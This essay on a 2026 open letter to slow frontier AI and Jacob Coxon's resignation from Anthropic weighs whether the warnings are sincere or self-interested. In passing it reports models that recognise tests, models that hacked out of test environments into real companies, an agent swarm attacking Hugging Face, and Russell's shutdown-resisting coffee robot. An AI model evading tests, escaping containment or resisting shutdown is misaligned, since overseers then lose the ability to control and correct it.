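The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of that day's list, which has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anthropic accounted for 533 of the signatures, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The total reached 1,171 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). It was 1,386 on 19 September, so about 95% of the signers had joined within the first week, before Coxon was publicly known.

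The share of eligible people who signed is easier to estimate for this letter than for earlier ones, because only people at a few companies could sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of employees on LinkedIn. He found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% across the three. LinkedIn's totals include many people who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Nobody knows how many of the other 96% disagreed, had not seen the letter or did not want to sign.

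The senior signatories are more striking than the percentage. They include Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The fear of losing control is hard to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy when so many people in charge of building frontier AI have put their names to it.

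But Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so the signers were not rebelling against their employers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing probably carried little risk for staff at those two companies.

### Who gave the 10% figure

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", possibly this decade.

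Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did when he replied to Coxon that night. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." By "we" he could have meant his team, his company or AI researchers in general, but he gave the estimate as his own, not Anthropic's.

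Other people soon joined in. The table sets out what each of them said about the danger.

| Person | Role in September 2026 | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | AI "could kill us all", as its builders believe | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
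| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight team at Anthropic | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly the next few years | None |
| Paul Christiano | New member of OpenAI's board | Permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" | None | None |

The Chinese news site that reported Hinton's BBC interview mistakenly attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented the reply as a threat from Anthropic. Hubinger made no threat and was estimating the danger from AI in general, not only from Anthropic's models.

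Some reports change Hubinger's claims in smaller ways that are easier to miss. *I Agree With Jacob* (Paddo, 2026) quotes him correctly but summarises his estimate as "over 10% this decade", which shortens his ten-year period to about four years. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is not on a path to finding one, but Hubinger's wording leaves open the possibility that it is.

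Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, points out that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. But Hubinger's estimate is far more alarming, because he was talking about the death of every human being within ten years, whereas AI Impacts asked about extinction or severe disempowerment with no time limit.

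### What Coxon knew, and how others responded

Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, but he had not specialised in safety and had been at Anthropic only briefly. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had worked there for four months, while paddo repeats a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that a company in a race would eventually "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought testing was becoming less reliable because models now recognise tests. He said this had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

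Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, supported him. This makes it hard to deny that serious people inside the company fear extinction, but three safety researchers at one company are too small and unusual a sample to establish that "the people building AI" as a whole do. Marks, speaking for himself, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The list of signatories in July fits that claim, but he gave no data for it.

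Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay he had just published, gave two reasons for concern. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

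In the essay Amodei did call for a slowdown, writing "We must slow the pace", which goes further than the letter he had signed in July. But he explained that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal on evaluators. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, so he and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about what to do.

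Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and that studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be well worth having.

Christiano once led OpenAI's alignment work, and he joined its board and safety committee the week Coxon resigned. Axios quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment". He did not say that anyone would build such a system, or when. His phrase "most people could die" is also weaker than Hubinger's "all humans".

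### Huang's dismissals

Revell reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%. Huang also complained that the warnings were "not grounded on science" and suggested that the people giving them had ulterior motives. Paddo could not find an original source for another quotation, in which Huang supposedly called Coxon's posts "outlandish", so the word can't yet be reliably attributed to him.

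Huang's 0% and Hubinger's 10% cover different periods, so both men could be right if all the danger lay between 2031 and 2036. But Huang contradicts Coxon and Marks, who thought a catastrophe was possible within a few years.

Taken literally, a probability of 0% is also a very strong claim. Under the usual rules of probability, a person who starts at zero must stay there, even after watching AI agents take over a power grid, because multiplying zero by any amount of new evidence still gives zero. Huang probably meant that the danger was too small to worry about, which is a reasonable position but needs an argument.

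His complaint about science is fair to Hubinger's number, since Hubinger offered no calculation for it, but less fair to the claims that came with it. Marks wrote that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, and that researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Other people can investigate both claims, much as METR investigated the Hugging Face attack.

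Like Huang, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". According to The Next Web, he thinks tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

### How alarm could pay

The timing of the September warnings makes the suspicion of self-interest understandable. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public. Nolan reports that it aimed to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. If alarm can help sell AI, as Ball suspected, it could also help sell AI companies' shares.

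Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Amodei himself said it was a benefit that companies could gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that agreed to slow down together might also save money they would have spent on competing. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, acknowledged that such coordination raises antitrust issues.

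Safety rules can help large companies too. If compulsory audits cost each developer $200 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.4% of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $250 million would spend 80%. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators covers only frontier companies, so it would exempt most start-ups but apply to any that caught up with the leaders.

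The companies' conduct has added to the suspicion. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote in response to the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a new model in August and that this model was significantly more powerful than the best one it had released.

None of this requires anyone to lie. A person who believes that AI is dangerous and that a careful company should build it first may find a very well-paid job at a company that agrees. The belief then justifies the job, the salary gives the employee a reason to keep the belief, and they may never have to ask which came first. In a post that paddo reproduces, Coxon described this reasoning at Anthropic, writing that staff trust no other company to be responsible and so feel obliged to take the risk themselves. As far as anyone can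 tell, the belief is sincere, but it also benefits the people who hold it.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

If the warnings were only marketing, people would rarely give them when doing so costs them money or harms their employer. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, which has only his account of the loss. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked that company as well, so those shares are a poor explanation for what he wrote.

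Critics found that Coxon's posts were less spontaneous than they appeared. According to paddo, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before the first post went up. He had evidently planned the publicity, but whistleblowers usually want people to hear them, and the planning is no reason to think he was insincere.

Resigning is not always a lasting financial sacrifice. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists earlier people who left with warnings, including Hinton in 2023 and Sutskever and Jan Leike in 2024. Hinton kept no financial stake in AI, but Leike moved to Anthropic and Sutskever started his own company, so both have one again.

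In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. People in that position had little to gain from making their employer's technology sound frightening.

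Hubinger did not resign, but part of his reply was plainly against his employer's interest. As its head of alignment science, he said weeks before a share sale that the company had no plan for making superintelligence safe. A company using fear to sell shares might let its staff say that AI is immensely powerful, but it would hardly want them to say this. Nolan notes that both companies would have to disclose the risks of their business to investors anyway. The warnings also caught the attention of politicians who could restrict the companies. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence.

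OpenAI planned to delay its share sale, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026). The sale's timetable had been slipping before Coxon resigned, so the delay may have had little to do with the warnings. But it fits poorly with the theory that the companies raised the alarm in order to sell shares.

Coxon also said that executives choose "sensible" words for the press and express more fear in private. If the fear were a sales pitch, they should express more of it in public. Axios reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". A determined sceptic could reply that these people were also speaking to the press, so their remarks may not show what they say in private.

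### Warnings from before the companies existed

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks in 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". The work he cites is a technical paper on accidents, with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The paper is good evidence that his interest in safety predates Anthropic, but it did not warn of extinction, and he was already earning his living from AI by then.

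Turing, Wiener and Good are better examples because none of them had an AI company to profit from, although Good, writing in 1965, did want someone to build an ultraintelligent machine. The idea that people might lose control of intelligent machines is therefore much older than anyone's financial interest in it. This does not show why a particular executive repeats it today, since that executive may have a new motive for repeating an argument first made honestly.

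The views of academics also help test the charge of self-interest. Stuart Russell made his case as a professor, and many of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys had no part in building frontier models. In the UCL survey, the fear was about as common in universities as in industry, which counts against the idea that companies invented it to raise their share prices.

Academics have interests too. They compete for grants and attention, and some run organisations that depend on donors who worry about AI. But they do not all gain when Anthropic's valuation rises, so the argument about share prices cannot explain their views.

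### The same test for people who reassure

Nvidia sells the chips used to train and run AI. A slowdown in frontier AI development would probably reduce its orders, so Huang has an obvious interest in telling governments there is no danger. Zuckerberg's company builds AI models and would be subject to rules on frontier AI. Neither man gave up anything by dismissing the warnings.

Nvidia and Meta also backed another open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. According to Willison, Microsoft led it and 235 companies signed. He reads it as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting models that anyone can download. Nvidia can sell chips to everyone who runs such a model. Willison notes that the signers also defended distillation, which is training one model on the output of another.

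Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. It sells access to models that nobody else can download, and Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which helps competitors catch up. His position suited Anthropic's business as much as Huang's suited Nvidia's. But OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and later signed the open-weights letter, so a company's interests do not always predict its opinions.

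The signers of the open-weights letter made a serious safety argument that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The argument may be true even though many of the signers would profit from it. People who want Anthropic's warnings to be considered fairly should consider this argument fairly too.

Amodei has accused the industry of dishonestly understating AI's risks, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about them. Companies have often had reason to play down the dangers of what they sell, as IBM did when it reassured the public about electronic brains in 1960. AI is unusual because both alarm and reassurance might be profitable, so it is easy to dismiss anything people in the business say as self-interested.

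Sceptics who don't sell chips or models deserve more weight than Huang on this test. Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the extinction scenarios and have published their reasons. Excluding everyone with a financial stake in AI would still leave credible people on both sides.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Goldman's way of weighing testimony can show how much a speaker's motive should matter. A warning's weight depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is serious than if it is not. An example has three speakers and a reader who starts by giving a 10% chance that the danger is serious.

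| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Reader's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains somewhat from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A motive can make testimony worthless as evidence, as it does when the speaker would warn regardless of the risk. It does not push the estimate below 10%, because the fact that someone is paid to say something is not evidence that it is false. Likewise, if Huang would have said 0% whatever the truth, his reassurance should not change the reader's estimate.

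Unlike testimony, an argument is something people can check without trusting whoever made it. If a locksmith says a back door will not lock, the owner can try it. The locksmith's hope of selling a new lock is a good reason to try the door, but it does not change whether the door locks. Likewise, Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to stop people from switching it off even if the head of an AI company had thought of the example.

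Motives therefore matter most for claims that nobody else can check. Hubinger's 10% estimate is his own judgement, and a reader who distrusts Anthropic may reasonably ignore it. His colleagues' agreement adds little, since they share his employer and much of his training. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI to believe that the attack on Hugging Face happened, because Hugging Face discovered it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved.

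Karpf, one of Amodei's sharper critics, agrees with him that commercial competition can make AI's risks worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He uses the self-interest argument to oppose letting the industry police itself, not to deny the danger. The argument is strongest there, because a company's financial interests are a better reason to keep it from writing its own rules than to conclude that no rules are necessary.
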